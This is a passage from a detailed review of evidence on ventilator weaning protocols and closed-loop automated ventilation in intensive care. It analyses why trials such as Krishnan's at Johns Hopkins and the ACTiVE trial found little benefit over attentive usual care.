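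Chance may also explain part of the surgical figure. One of the three surgical trials, in Bangkok, stopped after 100 of a planned 352 patients because, the researchers wrote, the results were already significant. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to exaggerate the benefit, since researchers are most likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

Many other factors could account for the unexplained variation, including how the protocols differed. The protocols had from 5 to 19 criteria for readiness, and only two of the 17 trials used the same one. The 26% is therefore best read as an average of many different effects, and a hospital that adopts a protocol could see a much larger effect or almost none.

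### Deaths, blinding and usual care

These results don't show that protocols save lives. If 30 in 100 patients would die in hospital under usual care, the confidence interval runs from 26 to 36 deaths under a protocol, so protocols could bring a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm. Cochrane's finding of no added harm is similarly uncertain. The best estimate is that slightly fewer protocol patients needed the breathing tube again, but the trials can't rule out a modest increase.

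Ventilators do damage, so shorter ventilation might be expected to reduce deaths. *The impact of an intensive care telemedicine program on weaning* cites earlier research that linked delays in starting weaning to lower long-term survival. However, physicians also delay weaning in patients who are doing badly, so the delay may not cause their deaths. The pooled trials counted deaths only in intensive care or in hospital, which would miss a benefit that appeared later, and none of them measured quality of life. Patients did not leave hospital noticeably sooner, although a day less with a tube in the throat is presumably a benefit in itself.

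Nurses inevitably know which patients are on a protocol. This matters more for time on the ventilator than for deaths, because staff who know the patient's group decide when ventilation ends. Staff who believe in the protocol may try harder with protocol patients, which would exaggerate the benefit. But the trials randomised patients rather than hospitals, so the same physicians often treated both groups. They could have picked up habits from the protocol and used them with the other patients, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is. We can't tell from the trials which bias was stronger.

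A bigger problem in judging whether rules beat experts is that most trials barely described usual care. In 12 of the 17, the researchers wrote only that physicians weaned patients at their own discretion. Readers can't tell whether an attentive specialist saw the control patients several times a day or an overworked junior doctor saw them once. Blackwood and colleagues rated the evidence on total ventilation time as moderate in quality, and the evidence on the time from readiness to the end of ventilation as low. The second measure also favours protocols almost automatically, because many of them limit the breathing trial that ends the process to two hours or less.

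### Reviews and guidelines since 2014

Later reviews have added little new randomised evidence on adults. In *Nurse-led weaning protocols*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) pooled six studies and found that patients spent 1.78 fewer days on ventilators when nurses led the weaning than when physicians did. Results varied considerably between studies (I² of 82%), and there was no clear effect on deaths. Only three of the studies were randomised, and Wang and colleagues judged all three to be at high risk of bias. One included just seven infants, and the other two were already in the Cochrane review.

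Guideline panels favour weaning protocols but disagree about how firmly to recommend them. In 2017, Girard, Alhazzani and colleagues, in *An Official American Thoracic Society/American College of Chest Physicians Clinical Practice Guideline*, suggested a protocol for adults who had spent more than 24 hours on a ventilator. Their recommendation was conditional, meaning that most patients would want the protocol but many would not, and they rated the evidence as low-certainty. They also warned against applying their guideline "by rote", since no guideline can allow for every patient's circumstances.

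German specialists were more confident in the 2025 update of the *S3 guideline on sepsis*. They strongly and unanimously recommended a weaning protocol for sepsis patients after 24 hours of ventilation, although they knew of no new high-quality trials. They relied on a Japanese meta-analysis in Tasaka, Ohshimo and colleagues (2022), *ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021*, which put the saving at 29 hours. It also estimated a 27% lower risk of death, which was more favourable than Cochrane's estimate, but the confidence interval ran from 46% lower to 1% higher. *Expert consensus–based clinical practice guidelines for Care and weaning procedures* made no recommendation on protocols for patients who breathe through a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the neck. Most of the trials had studied sedated patients with a tube through the mouth, and patients with a tracheostomy are usually more awake.

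A new trial comparing weaning protocols with physicians' unaided judgement would now be hard to run in many countries. Surveys cited by Blackwood and colleagues found protocols in 71% of Canadian intensive care units and 61% of British ones, but only 8% of Greek ones. Where a protocol is already usual care, researchers can compare it with another protocol or with a computer, but they would have to withhold the protocol from some patients to repeat the original comparison.

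## Where did weaning protocols fail to help, and why?

At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, patients came off the ventilator about as quickly under their physicians' judgement as under a protocol. Krishnan and colleagues had modelled their protocol on the one that worked for Ely and colleagues, but loosened it slightly. Nurses and therapists could start a breathing trial without a physician's order, patients could go on to the breathing index while still receiving blood pressure drugs, and they had to breathe unaided for only one hour instead of two. Since the rule had hardly changed, the usual care at Johns Hopkins is the obvious place to look for an explanation.

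### Attention without a protocol

Between April 2000 and July 2001, Krishnan and colleagues enrolled 299 patients who had needed a ventilator for at least 24 hours. They used odd and even hospital numbers to determine which patients would be weaned under the protocol.

| Outcome | Protocol (154 patients) | Usual care (145 patients) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median time on the ventilator | 60.4 hours | 68.0 hours | 0.61 |
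| Came off the ventilator before leaving intensive care | 74.7% | 75.2% | 0.92 |
| Back on the ventilator within 48 hours | 5.8% | 6.9% | 0.71 |
| Median stay in intensive care | 115 hours | 146 hours | 0.10 |
| Died in hospital | 36.4% | 33.1% | 0.55 |

Assigning patients by odd and even numbers is not true randomisation, because anyone who sees the number knows which group the patient will join and could find a reason to exclude them. This probably did little harm here, since physicians excluded only six patients and staff overlooked four. More of the protocol patients had pneumonia or acute lung injury (33% against 21%), but adjusting for the reason for ventilation did not change the result.

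The trial was small for its purpose. Krishnan and colleagues had planned for an 82% chance of detecting a difference of 24 hours in ventilation time. A 26% reduction, the average in the Cochrane review, would have cut the median from 68 hours to about 50, and the trial was less likely to detect that 18-hour difference. The result is therefore compatible with both no benefit and a fairly ordinary one.

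Staff seem to have followed the protocol well. They carried out the daily screen on 86.1% of patient-days, measured the breathing index on 84.5% of the days when a patient passed the screen, and went on to a breathing trial on 88.3% of the days when the index allowed it. But a patient who was ready needed all three steps on the same day. If staff missed each step independently, the chance of that was:

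0.861 × 0.845 × 0.883 = 0.64

About one ready patient in three would then have waited at least another day. Some omissions were presumably sensible, such as when a patient was away for a procedure, but Krishnan and colleagues could not tell these from oversights. Staff in Kollef's trial screened patients only 60% of the time and their protocol still did better, so missed steps are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

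Krishnan and colleagues thought the protocol failed to help mainly because their unit had so many physicians. The unit, at Johns Hopkins, had 14 beds, two senior physicians and ten trainees. The physicians worked in two teams and spent about three hours every morning going from bed to bed. Most stayed in the unit all day, and three stayed overnight. Krishnan and colleagues asked the researchers from the earlier trials about their staffing and calculated the hours of physician presence per bed per day. Johns Hopkins had about 9.5, compared with 3.5 in Ely's trial, 4.0 in Kollef's and 4.7 in Marelich's.

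Physicians attend to unstable patients first, so where physicians are scarce, a stable patient who only needs to come off the ventilator may wait until the next day. Under a protocol, a nurse or therapist attends to that patient instead. With two to three times as many physician-hours, there may be no such delay for a protocol to prevent.

The staffing explanation is plausible mostly because it fits Ely's trial, where nearly all the time saved came after patients were ready. The staffing comparison itself is weak evidence. Krishnan and colleagues made it after they knew the result, and the four hospitals differed in many other ways. Among the three earlier trials, the one with the most physician-hours reported the largest benefit, contrary to this explanation. Physicians may also be in the unit without thinking about weaning.

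Krishnan and colleagues' second possible explanation was a printed form that the trainees filled in for every patient every day. It covered each system of the body, and the hospitals in the three earlier trials had nothing like it. The form did not mention weaning, but it may have prompted the team to discuss the ventilator each morning. If so, patients in both groups were already benefiting from a codified rule that specified what physicians should look at but left the decision to them.

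### Tobin and Morris

Martin Tobin, who edited the journal that published the trial and had helped to devise the breathing index, drew a much stronger conclusion. In an editorial quoted in *Clinical trial of a weaning protocol* (Morris, 2004), he said he expected an intelligent physician who adapts research findings to each patient to outperform "the inflexible application" of a protocol. The argument is appealing because a physician who has read the research behind a protocol knows what the protocol's writers knew and can also see the patient.

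Alan Morris, a long-standing advocate of detailed protocols, agreed with Tobin that the interesting question was "what was right with usual care". He thought that "usual care" was a misleading name for treatment in a unit with so many physicians and a daily checklist. He also argued that the care of the two groups had probably grown alike during the trial, for four reasons:

- Another hospital where the same trainees worked already used the protocol.
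- All the nurses and therapists at Johns Hopkins had spent two months learning it before the trial.
- Physicians could use other methods for protocol patients, and could ask for the breathing index for usual care patients.
- Nurses and therapists could interrupt a breathing trial in either group.

If care did converge, Krishnan and colleagues would have needed many more patients to detect a difference. Morris accepted the team's conclusion that a protocol may be unnecessary in a unit like theirs. He rejected Tobin's conclusion because neither this trial nor the wider research on medical error supported it.

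The data support Morris over Tobin. Physicians working without the protocol did not outperform those who had it. Patients in the protocol group spent less time on the ventilator and in intensive care, though chance could easily explain both differences. Physicians could also override the protocol, so nobody applied it inflexibly. Because the trial compared physicians who had a protocol with physicians who did not, it could not have tested Tobin's claim even if those without one had done better.

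Tobin's general argument is also weaker than it sounds, because the experts in the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled usually had all the formula's information and more, yet seldom did better than the formula. His argument is strongest for patients who repeatedly fail breathing trials. Somebody then has to work out whether the cause is the heart, the muscles or the patient's fear, and Meehl himself left such open-ended questions to clinicians. Most patients who came off the ventilator at Johns Hopkins were simpler cases. More than half of those in the protocol group needed only one breathing trial, as did 65% of those in a sample from usual care.

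Morris's idea of convergence is harder to judge. Krishnan and colleagues reviewed the charts of 50 usual care patients, 34 of whom had come off the ventilator. Physicians had weaned them by several methods and did not routinely record the breathing index, so they were not copying the protocol step by step. They could still have picked up the habit of asking every morning whether each patient was ready, which the charts would not show. However, in much of the earlier research the same physicians also treated both groups, and the groups still differed, so only the first of Morris's reasons is specific to Baltimore.

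Records from before the two months of training would help settle this. If patients had typically spent far longer than 68 hours on the ventilator, usual care must have improved as the protocol came in, and Morris would be right. If they had already been spending about 68 hours, staffing or the printed form would be the better explanation. Krishnan and colleagues did not report the earlier figure, but they acknowledged that staff may have changed their habits because they knew about the trial.

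In a later dispute over the earlier trials, Tobin wrote that 76% of the usual care patients in Ely's 1996 trial, and none of the protocol patients, had been managed with intermittent mandatory ventilation, in which the machine delivers a set number of breaths and staff gradually reduce it. This may be the least effective way to wean a patient, according to a review of weaning protocols in ICU Management & Practice (2011). If Tobin was right, the protocol's success was due more to a poor technique in usual care than to poor judgement by physicians. Ely (2007), in *Comment on "Remembrance of weaning past"*, replied that Tobin's claim was a factual error. The method was rare at Johns Hopkins, where physicians had used it for only 2 of the 34 patients in the chart review.

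The remaining explanation, close to the one Krishnan and colleagues gave, is that a protocol adds little that a trial of 299 patients can detect when physicians already look at every patient every day. A hospital with few physicians might still adopt a protocol that does no better than usual care, because nurses and therapists can run it. Krishnan and colleagues warned against using it to replace staff, since a skilled person at the bedside also notices problems that no protocol covers. They pointed out that about a third of their patients died, while a standard score of illness severity predicted about half. The lower death rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the number of physicians was the reason.

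### Patients who can breathe but are not awake

In neurosurgical patients, physicians knew the protocol's result but mostly declined to act on it. In *Predictors of successful extubation in neurosurgical patients*, Namen, Ely and colleagues (2001) randomised 100 patients over 14 months. A study physician told the neurosurgical team when a patient passed the breathing trial. Essentially the same intervention had shortened ventilation by a day and a half in Ely's earlier trial, but here the median was six days on the ventilator in both groups.

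Of the 49 patients in the intervention group, 40 passed a breathing trial. But 126 of the 167 successful trials (75%) did not lead to an attempt to remove the tube on the same day, usually because the surgeons were worried about the patient's level of consciousness. The median delay was two days. A patient with a brain injury may have healthy lungs and still be unable to keep the airway clear once the tube is out. Every item in the protocol was about breathing or circulation, so the surgeons could not use it to judge whether a patient was conscious enough to do this.

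Namen and colleagues then checked whether a patient's level of consciousness predicted successful extubation. They used the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores eye, verbal and movement responses from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully awake). When the score was 8 or more, 75% of extubations succeeded, compared with 33% when it was lower. Each extra point raised the odds of success by 39%. If a patient with a score of 6 had an even chance, a patient with a score of 10 would have odds of 1.39⁴, or about 3.7 to 1, a 79% chance.

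So the surgeons seem to have had good reason to hesitate over the least conscious patients, but it is less clear that they hesitated over the right ones. Namen and colleagues only know what happened to patients whose tubes the surgeons chose to remove, so nobody knows how the others would have fared if their tubes had been removed on the day they passed the protocol's test.

A large observational study by Coplin and colleagues points the other way. Nanavaty's *Implications of Extubation Delay in Brain-Injured Patients* reports that patients in the study whose extubation was delayed after they met the usual criteria had more complications and longer stays. Physicians may have delayed longest with the patients who looked worst. Coplin and colleagues also found no significant link between the coma score and the result of extubation. Relias Media's *A New Approach to Predicting Extubation Failure*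 attributes the conflict between the studies to their different patients and aims, which may be right but gives a neurosurgeon little guidance.

Whoever is right about the score, this was not a broken-leg case, because impaired consciousness is common among neurosurgical patients and any nurse can measure it. The protocol's writers could have included it, and later protocols did. One for neurological patients, registered with the Australian and New Zealand registry of clinical trials (ANZCTR), requires a coma score of at least 8, a clearly audible cough, and suctioning of the windpipe no more than twice an hour. Navalesi, Frigerio and colleagues tested a systematic approach of this kind against physicians' judgement alone in *Rate of reintubation in mechanically ventilated neurosurgical and neurologic patients*. Their study included more than 300 patients, and fewer of those in the systematic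 group had to be reintubated.

### How much time is there to save in children?

Randolph, Wypij and colleagues randomised 182 children at ten North American hospitals to one of two weaning protocols or to none (*Effect of mechanical ventilator weaning protocols on respiratory outcomes in infants and children*, 2002). The median time to wean was 1.6 days with one protocol, 1.8 days with the other and 2.0 days with none. Weaning was already so short without a protocol that a protocol couldn't save much time.

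The researchers may also have found so little benefit because they tested whether each child was ready to come off the ventilator before randomisation, and included only those who failed in the comparison. In the adult trials, much of the benefit came from finding patients who were ready to come off but still on the ventilator. Here, staff had already identified such children before the groups were formed. The trial therefore showed that a protocol does little to speed up the gradual reduction of support, but it did not test what a daily search for ready children would have achieved.

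A trial in Brazil helps on that point, because usual care there included neither a daily screen nor a breathing trial, while the protocol included both. According to Cochrane's *The usefulness of protocols for reducing the time children spend mechanically ventilated*, the trial enrolled 260 children, and those on the protocol spent an average of 32 fewer hours on the ventilator than those given usual care (confidence interval 8 to 56 hours). *Ventilation-Weaning Protocols in Children Admitted to Pediatric Intensive Care Units* (Almeida, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar reduction of 1.2 days, but with an interval of only 1.13 to 1.27 days. Such a narrow interval is hard to believe for 260 children with very different illnesses, so Cochrane's is safer to use.

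Almeida and colleagues also describe an Indian trial in which physicians in the usual care group were already screening children daily and running breathing trials. The protocol group differed mainly in having an extra kind of breathing trial. Time on the ventilator did not clearly differ between the groups, but with 76 children the study could have missed a difference of two or three days.

Two other trials, one British and one American, had enough patients. Both combined a weaning protocol with a sedation protocol. Almeida and colleagues pooled their results, which covered 11,188 children, and found that those treated with the protocols spent an average of 0.02 days, or about half an hour, longer on the ventilator. The confidence interval ran from three hours shorter to four hours longer.

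That calculation is unfair to the British trial, however, because its hospitals switched from usual care to the protocol one after another. The protocol patients were therefore treated later on average, so the raw comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed over those months. After adjusting for hospital and date, the British researchers found that ventilation was about six hours shorter under the protocol. Almeida and colleagues doubt that six hours matters clinically.

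On paper, British children's units seemed to have room to improve. *The implausibility of 'usual care' in an open system* reports a survey in which no unit had formal criteria for deciding when a child was ready to wean, and breathing trials were uncommon. In this respect the units were more like the Brazilian hospitals than Johns Hopkins. Either their informal practice was better than it looked, or something other than the recognition of readiness was delaying weaning.

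### Steps that add delay

Part of a protocol can delay weaning. Tanios, Nevins and colleagues (2006), in *A randomized, controlled trial of the role of weaning predictors*, isolated one such part, the breathing index. They screened 304 patients at three teaching hospitals every day for oxygen level, cough and secretions, alertness and stable circulation. Staff measured the index in every patient but used it in only one group, where patients had to score 105 or lower, as well as pass the screen, before they could have a two-hour breathing trial.

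Weaning took a median of 3.0 days when the index counted towards the decision and 2.0 days when it did not (p = 0.04). Ignoring the index did no visible harm, as the two groups had similar rates of failed extubation and death. The p-value is only just below the conventional threshold, so the true delay could be much smaller than a day, but little in the results supports keeping the index.

The index predicted well in its original study. It probably failed to help here because of which patients reached it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the index wrongly stops 20% of patients who could pass a breathing trial and rightly stops 60% of those who could not. Among 100 patients of whom only 20 could pass, it stops 4 wrongly and 48 rightly, so 8% of its stops are mistakes. Among 100 patients who have already passed a careful screen, 80 of whom could pass the breathing trial, it stops 16 wrongly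 and 12 rightly, so 57% of its stops are mistakes. Its error rates are the same in both groups, but the screen has already removed most of the patients the index would have rightly stopped.

The two kinds of mistake also have very different consequences. If the index wrongly holds a patient back, they wait until at least the next day for a breathing trial, whereas a patient wrongly let through fails a supervised trial and goes back on the ventilator. Relias Media describes how American guidelines had moved from predicting whether a patient could breathe alone to checking by trying it. When a trial is easy and fairly safe, predicting the result first mostly adds another chance of holding the patient back.

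The index may also have reduced the benefit of the Johns Hopkins protocol. Staff there measured it on 343 patient-days and it was above 105 on 120 of them, so the protocol held patients back on about a third of the days when they had passed the screen. Physicians in the usual care group didn't have this restriction. But Ely and colleagues included the index in their daily check and still saw a large benefit, so it can't explain the Johns Hopkins result by itself.

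Almeida and colleagues suspect a similar problem in an Iranian trial with 68 children. Its protocol required staff to lower the ventilator's support to minimal levels before assessing whether a child was ready to come off it. Many children can come off from higher levels, so this step could delay them unnecessarily. Almeida and colleagues calculated, using data from 55 of the children, that the protocol group spent 1.67 days longer on the ventilator, with a confidence interval from almost zero (0.01 days) to 3.33 days. However, in the trial's own report, *A Randomized Clinical Trial to Compare the Criteria of Readiness for Extubation*, Keivanfar, Sadeghizadeh and colleagues (2020) concluded that the type of protocol made no difference to time on the ventilator. Almeida and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. The suspected mechanism is plausible, but this trial hardly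 demonstrates it.

The delay can also come from a requirement for human approval. ICU Management & Practice describes a controlled study in two large British intensive care units, where the protocol did not shorten ventilation once the researchers allowed for diagnosis and severity of illness. Experienced nurses there had been used to reducing support on their own initiative. Under the protocol, a nurse who found that a patient was ready had to get the duty consultant's agreement before going further. The researchers thought this new step may at times have held back nurses who would otherwise have gone ahead. The senior physicians had also refused to include a breathing trial, partly because they wanted to keep control of weaning and partly because they were uneasy about inexperienced staff applying a protocol.

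### Protocols that stay on paper

Staff may not follow the protocol. Krishnan and colleagues cite an attempt to use a protocol on a larger scale after it had worked in one setting. The share of eligible patients who had a breathing trial ranged from 10% to 81%. When the share is as low as 10%, a study of the protocol mostly measures the results of usual care.

A Dutch study by Duyndam and colleagues shows how this can happen even when managers are keen. It compared 212 children treated before their unit introduced a nurse-led protocol with 212 treated afterwards. The median time on the ventilator was 42.5 hours before and 44.5 hours after. The share of patients on the kind of ventilator support the protocol prescribed rose from 56% to 70%, so on this measure practice changed for only about one child in seven. According to Wang and colleagues, nurses still lacked confidence in leading the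 weaning, despite training and encouragement.

Many of the children also met the criteria for extubation at night, when fewer physicians were on duty and those physicians preferred to wait until morning. This is a reasonable precaution when there may be nobody experienced nearby to reinsert a small child's breathing tube, but it limits what any protocol can achieve. If staff remove tubes only from eight in the morning, a child whom a nurse finds ready at midnight is extubated no sooner than one found ready at six.

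*Sedation AND Weaning In Children (SANDWICH)*, the published plan for the British trial of sedation and weaning, reports that most British children's units made no changes to ventilator settings overnight. This could be one reason why the trial saved only about six hours, although the results that Almeida and colleagues summarise do not test it. A hospital that makes no changes overnight would gain more from an experienced physician on the night shift than from a better rule for recognising readiness.

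Physicians and nurses may disagree about whether there is a problem. In *Paediatric intensive care nurses and doctors perceptions*, a survey of one children's unit, 90% of the physicians thought experienced nurses should be allowed to wean patients, and they rated their own encouragement as high. The nurses felt they were getting little support. Both groups found the protocol restrictive.

Duyndam, Houmes and colleagues (2014), in *How to achieve adherence to a ventilation algorithm for critically ill children*, report that physicians followed a new set of ventilation rules more closely after education, reminders and changes to the unit's routine, and that the improvement lasted. One change was to have the ventilator set according to the rules before a child arrived from heart surgery, so following them took no extra effort.

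### Finding the cause

A trial that reports only total time on the ventilator can't separate these causes, because they all produce the same result: no difference between the groups. Separating them requires a record of when each patient became ready, who knew, and what the patient was waiting for. Namen and colleagues kept such a record, so their null result is more useful than most. Several causes can also operate at once, as they may have at Johns Hopkins.

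| Cause of failure | Example | Sign by which to recognise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual care already provides the attention that the protocol would add | Krishnan and colleagues: about 9.5 physician-hours per bed per day, and a daily printed form | Patients under usual care come off the ventilator soon after they become ready |
| The rule leaves out something that matters | Namen and colleagues: no measure of consciousness for neurosurgical patients | Physicians decline to act on most of the passes, and usually give the same reason |
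| There is little time left to save | Randolph and colleagues: children who weaned in about two days without a protocol | Weaning is already short, or staff have found the ready patients before the comparison begins |
| A step in the rule causes delay | Tanios and colleagues: the breathing index as a condition for a breathing trial | Patients come off sooner when staff skip the step, and no more of them need the tube back |
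| Staff do not carry out the rule, or cannot act on its result | Duyndam's study of nurse-led weaning: unconfident nurses, and extubation put off until morning | Records show missed steps, or ready patients waiting for a particular hour or person |
| The trial could not detect a benefit that was there | Morris's reading of the Johns Hopkins trial | The confidence interval includes a worthwhile benefit, or usual care improves once staff learn the protocol |

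## Does it help to let a machine carry out the protocol?

Nurses and therapists who carry out a protocol sometimes miss steps, and many check each patient only once or a few times a day. Closed-loop ventilation, in which software monitors the patient and adjusts the ventilator's settings, should solve both problems. Dozens of mostly small trials suggest that it shortens ventilation by about a quarter. But the first large trial, published online in *JAMA* in December 2025, found no benefit over a protocol that staff carried out carefully.

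### How closed-loop ventilation works

SmartCare/PS automates pressure support, a mode in which the patient starts every breath and the ventilator helps by adding pressure. Staff have to notice that the patient is ready for this mode and switch the software on. Rose, Presneill and colleagues (2008), in *A randomised, controlled trial of conventional versus automated weaning from mechanical ventilation*, describe what happens next:

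1. Every two or five minutes, the software measures how fast the patient is breathing, how large the breaths are, and how much carbon dioxide is in the air at the end of each breath out.
2. It checks whether these figures are within a "zone of comfort". For most patients, this means 12 to 30 breaths a minute, breaths of more than 300 millilitres, and carbon dioxide below 55 millimetres of mercury.
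3. It lowers the pressure, raises it or leaves it alone, to find the least help with which the patient stays in the zone.
4. When the pressure reaches a set minimum, usually 7 centimetres of water, the software monitors the patient for a further period, which was an hour in this trial. This is in effect a spontaneous breathing trial.
5. If the patient stays in the zone, the screen shows a recommendation to "consider separation" from the ventilator.

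Clinicians then decide whether to remove the tube. SmartCare does not measure consciousness, cough or secretions, so its recommendation means only that the patient can breathe with very little help.

Hamilton Medical's INTELLiVENT-ASV takes over much earlier. It covers the whole period from the start of ventilation to extubation, according to *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022). Staff enter the patient's sex and height, select a condition such as brain injury if one applies, and adjust the target ranges for oxygen and carbon dioxide if necessary. The software then controls the volume of air per minute, the oxygen concentration, and the pressure that stays in the lungs between breaths. It sets the volume of air from the exhaled carbon dioxide while the patient is passive, and from the breathing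 rate once the patient breathes actively, according to *Use of a fully closed-loop ventilation mode in long-term ventilated ICU patients* (Arnal, Garnero and colleagues, 2012).

The software also has to divide that air into breaths. Part of each breath only fills the windpipe and other airways, where the blood can't take up oxygen. Suppose that part is 150 millilitres and the patient needs 5 litres of useful air a minute. Either 10 breaths of 650 millilitres or 25 breaths of 350 millilitres would provide it. The large breaths stretch the lungs further, while the small ones waste more air, since the ventilator must move 8.75 litres a minute instead of 6.5. The software uses a formula to find the combination of breath size and rate that takes the least work, and recalculates it as the patient changes.

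The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a summary of the *JAMA* trial, describes the weaning functions. Quick Wean gradually lowers the target for ventilation and adapts the support once the patient has taken five breaths in a row unaided. It restores the earlier support if the patient then stops breathing or runs short of oxygen. Another function runs a breathing trial of about 30 minutes and ends it automatically if the patient fails. Staff can override the settings at any time, and they still decide whether to extubate.

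### A benefit in Europe and none in Melbourne

Lellouche and colleagues published the first sizeable trial of SmartCare in 2006. Rose and colleagues report that it compared SmartCare with weaning by physicians under local guidelines, in 144 patients at five European intensive care units. Median weaning time was 3 days with SmartCare and 5 days without it, and median total time on the ventilator was 7.5 days with SmartCare and 12 days without it. Complications were similar in the two groups.

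Rose and colleagues then tested SmartCare at the Royal Melbourne Hospital and found no such benefit. They randomised 102 patients who had spent more than 24 hours on full ventilation. The median time from randomisation to successful extubation was 43 hours with SmartCare and 40 hours with usual care. The software changed the pressure a median of 34 times per patient and the staff 7 times, but the extra adjustments brought no visible gain.

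Each patient in Melbourne had a nurse at the bedside on every shift. Most of the nurses had a specialist qualification, and they could adjust the ventilator without waiting for a physician. In the European control groups, staff assessed readiness for extubation one to three times a day. The contrast resembles the one between Johns Hopkins and the earlier American hospitals, and Rose and colleagues explain it the same way. The Melbourne patients were also younger, more of them had injuries, and none had chronic obstructive lung disease, so they may have been easier to wean.

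Rose and colleagues also had the record that was missing at Johns Hopkins, of how long similar patients in the same unit had spent on the ventilator before the trial. A year earlier, the median was 117 hours, compared with 129 hours in the trial's control group, so the control nurses had probably not sped up because of the trial. However, with only 102 patients, the results were compatible with anything from a 25% lower to a 70% higher rate of successful extubation under SmartCare, so they cannot rule out a benefit as large as the European one.

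Staff in the control group also removed the tube from 39% of patients before lowering the pressure between breaths to the level that the trial required. In the SmartCare group, clinicians decided to remove it before the software recommended doing so in only 6% of patients. Because the software never misses a step, it also completes steps that an experienced nurse would skip, which may have cancelled out some of the time it saved.

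### Waiting for a person to act

Software can quickly detect that a patient is able to breathe unaided, but the patient may then wait for someone to remove the tube. Relias Media's *Automated Weaning* describes a 2013 pilot trial by Burns and colleagues, who compared an automated pressure support system with a written protocol in 97 patients at nine units. Patients passed their first breathing trial after a median of 1 day with the automated system and 4 days with the written protocol. They were first extubated after 3 days and 4.5 days respectively, so the difference between the groups shrank from 3 days to 1.5.

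Relias Media blames clinicians who are reluctant to trust anything but their own judgement. There is some evidence for this. Staff liked the automated system less than the written protocol and departed from the automated system nearly two and a half times as often. But the two breathing trials differed in how hard they were to reach. The automated system could start one whenever the patient was down to minimal support, while staff tested patients on the written protocol once a day.

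Of the 51 SmartCare patients in the Melbourne study, 31 waited more than an hour after meeting the criteria for separation. The researchers recorded mostly medical reasons, including a low coma score in 12 patients and worsening lungs in 8. Another 7 waited because nobody with enough experience of reinserting a tube was available. As with the neurosurgical patients whom Namen and colleagues studied, we can't tell whether those with low coma scores needed to wait.

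In all of these trials, as in Ely's 1996 trial, clinicians made the final decision about extubation, so the results can't show whether that step helps patients or only delays extubation.

### What 62 trials add up to

Rose, Schultz and colleagues reviewed 62 trials for Cochrane in *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (July 2025). The trials had 5,052 participants, almost all of them adults. Closed-loop systems shortened ventilation by 24% on average, or about 1.7 days for adults according to Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Can automated systems reduce the time people spend on breathing machines*. The review found little or no effect on deaths.

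Patients also needed the breathing tube put back (reintubation) less often. The difference was 3.7 percentage points, or about one patient in 27, according to NEJM Clinician. Shorter ventilation with fewer reintubations would mean that the machines improved weaning, rather than avoiding late tube removals by causing more premature ones. The reintubation results were consistent across trials, with an I² of 0%.

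The effect on ventilation time was much less consistent, with an I² of 87%. That is unsurprising, since the review combined 11 different systems and compared them with everything from physicians' unaided judgement to detailed protocols. The trials were also small, averaging about 80 patients, and small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Staff in every trial knew which patients were on the automated system.

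### The ACTiVE trial

Rose and colleagues searched for trials up to February 2024, too early to include the ACTiVE trial. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports ACTiVE's results from seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Researchers randomised adults within an hour of starting ventilation to automated ventilation with INTELLiVENT-ASV or conventional ventilation under a protocol, and analysed 1,201 of them.

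The researchers counted ventilator-free days, the days out of the first 28 on which a patient was alive and off the ventilator. A patient who leaves the ventilator for good after 4 days and survives scores 24, while one who dies on day 20 scores zero, even after two weeks of breathing unaided. The median was 16.7 days with the closed loop and 16.3 with conventional ventilation. The odds ratio, which compares the whole spread of scores rather than the medians, was 0.91, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.06 that included 1, the value for no difference.

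| Outcome | Closed loop in the Cochrane review | Closed loop against conventional ventilation in ACTiVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time on the ventilator | 24% shorter (18% to 30%) | 3.3 days against 2.6 days, among survivors |
| Risk of death | 6% lower (18% lower to 7% higher) | 37.2% against 36.5% within 28 days |
| Stay in intensive care | 14% shorter (9% to 18%) | No significant difference |
| Risk of needing the tube again | 27% lower (11% to 41%) | No significant difference |

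The trial could easily have missed a 24% cut in ventilation time on its main measure, ventilator-free days. The researchers planned it to detect an average difference of 1.5 days, but a 24% cut in the survivors' 2.6 days would save only about 15 hours, and over a third of patients died and scored zero however long they were ventilated. The direct comparison among survivors is more informative. Its confidence interval ran from no difference to 1.4 days longer with the closed loop, which makes a 15-hour saving unlikely.

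### Why did ACTiVE differ from the earlier trials?

After randomisation, ACTiVE excluded 150 of the 752 patients in the closed-loop group and 163 of the 762 in the conventional group because the researchers did not obtain written consent for them. Ventilation had to start before anyone could ask for consent, so the researchers asked relatives afterwards. The exclusions could hide a benefit only if the two groups lost different kinds of patients. This is possible, but the groups lost similar numbers and clinicians did not choose whom to exclude.

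High-quality usual care is a more likely explanation. Staff in the conventional group checked at least three times a day whether patients could move to supported breathing, and staff in both groups checked at least that often whether patients were ready for extubation. The Bottom Line notes that these clinicians had an interest in ventilation trials. NEJM Clinician notes that most of the earlier studies were small or took place in units where practice varied. A machine may therefore save no time where staff already check every eight hours, even if it saves a day where they check irregularly.

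Earlier evidence is mixed, though, on whether the benefit of automation depends on the comparison group. Rose, Schultz and colleagues' previous review, *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (2015), found similar proportional reductions in time whether the comparison was a protocol or usual care. Measured in hours, the reduction was clear only against usual care. An older Cochrane review of SmartCare alone, *SmartCare™ versus non-automated weaning strategies*, suggested the opposite, with a larger benefit against protocols. The results may differ partly because "protocol" covers very different kinds of care. The 2015 review classed Lellouche's comparison group as protocolised, but a local guideline that physicians consult once a day is very different from the care in ACTiVE.

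The type of patient may matter too. About half of the ACTiVE patients were on a ventilator because of a cardiac arrest or a neurological problem. Many were presumably waiting to regain consciousness, which adjusting the ventilator will not speed up. However, the researchers found no sign that the effect differed in cardiac arrest patients. ACTiVE also tested only one system, so it does not refute the SmartCare results.

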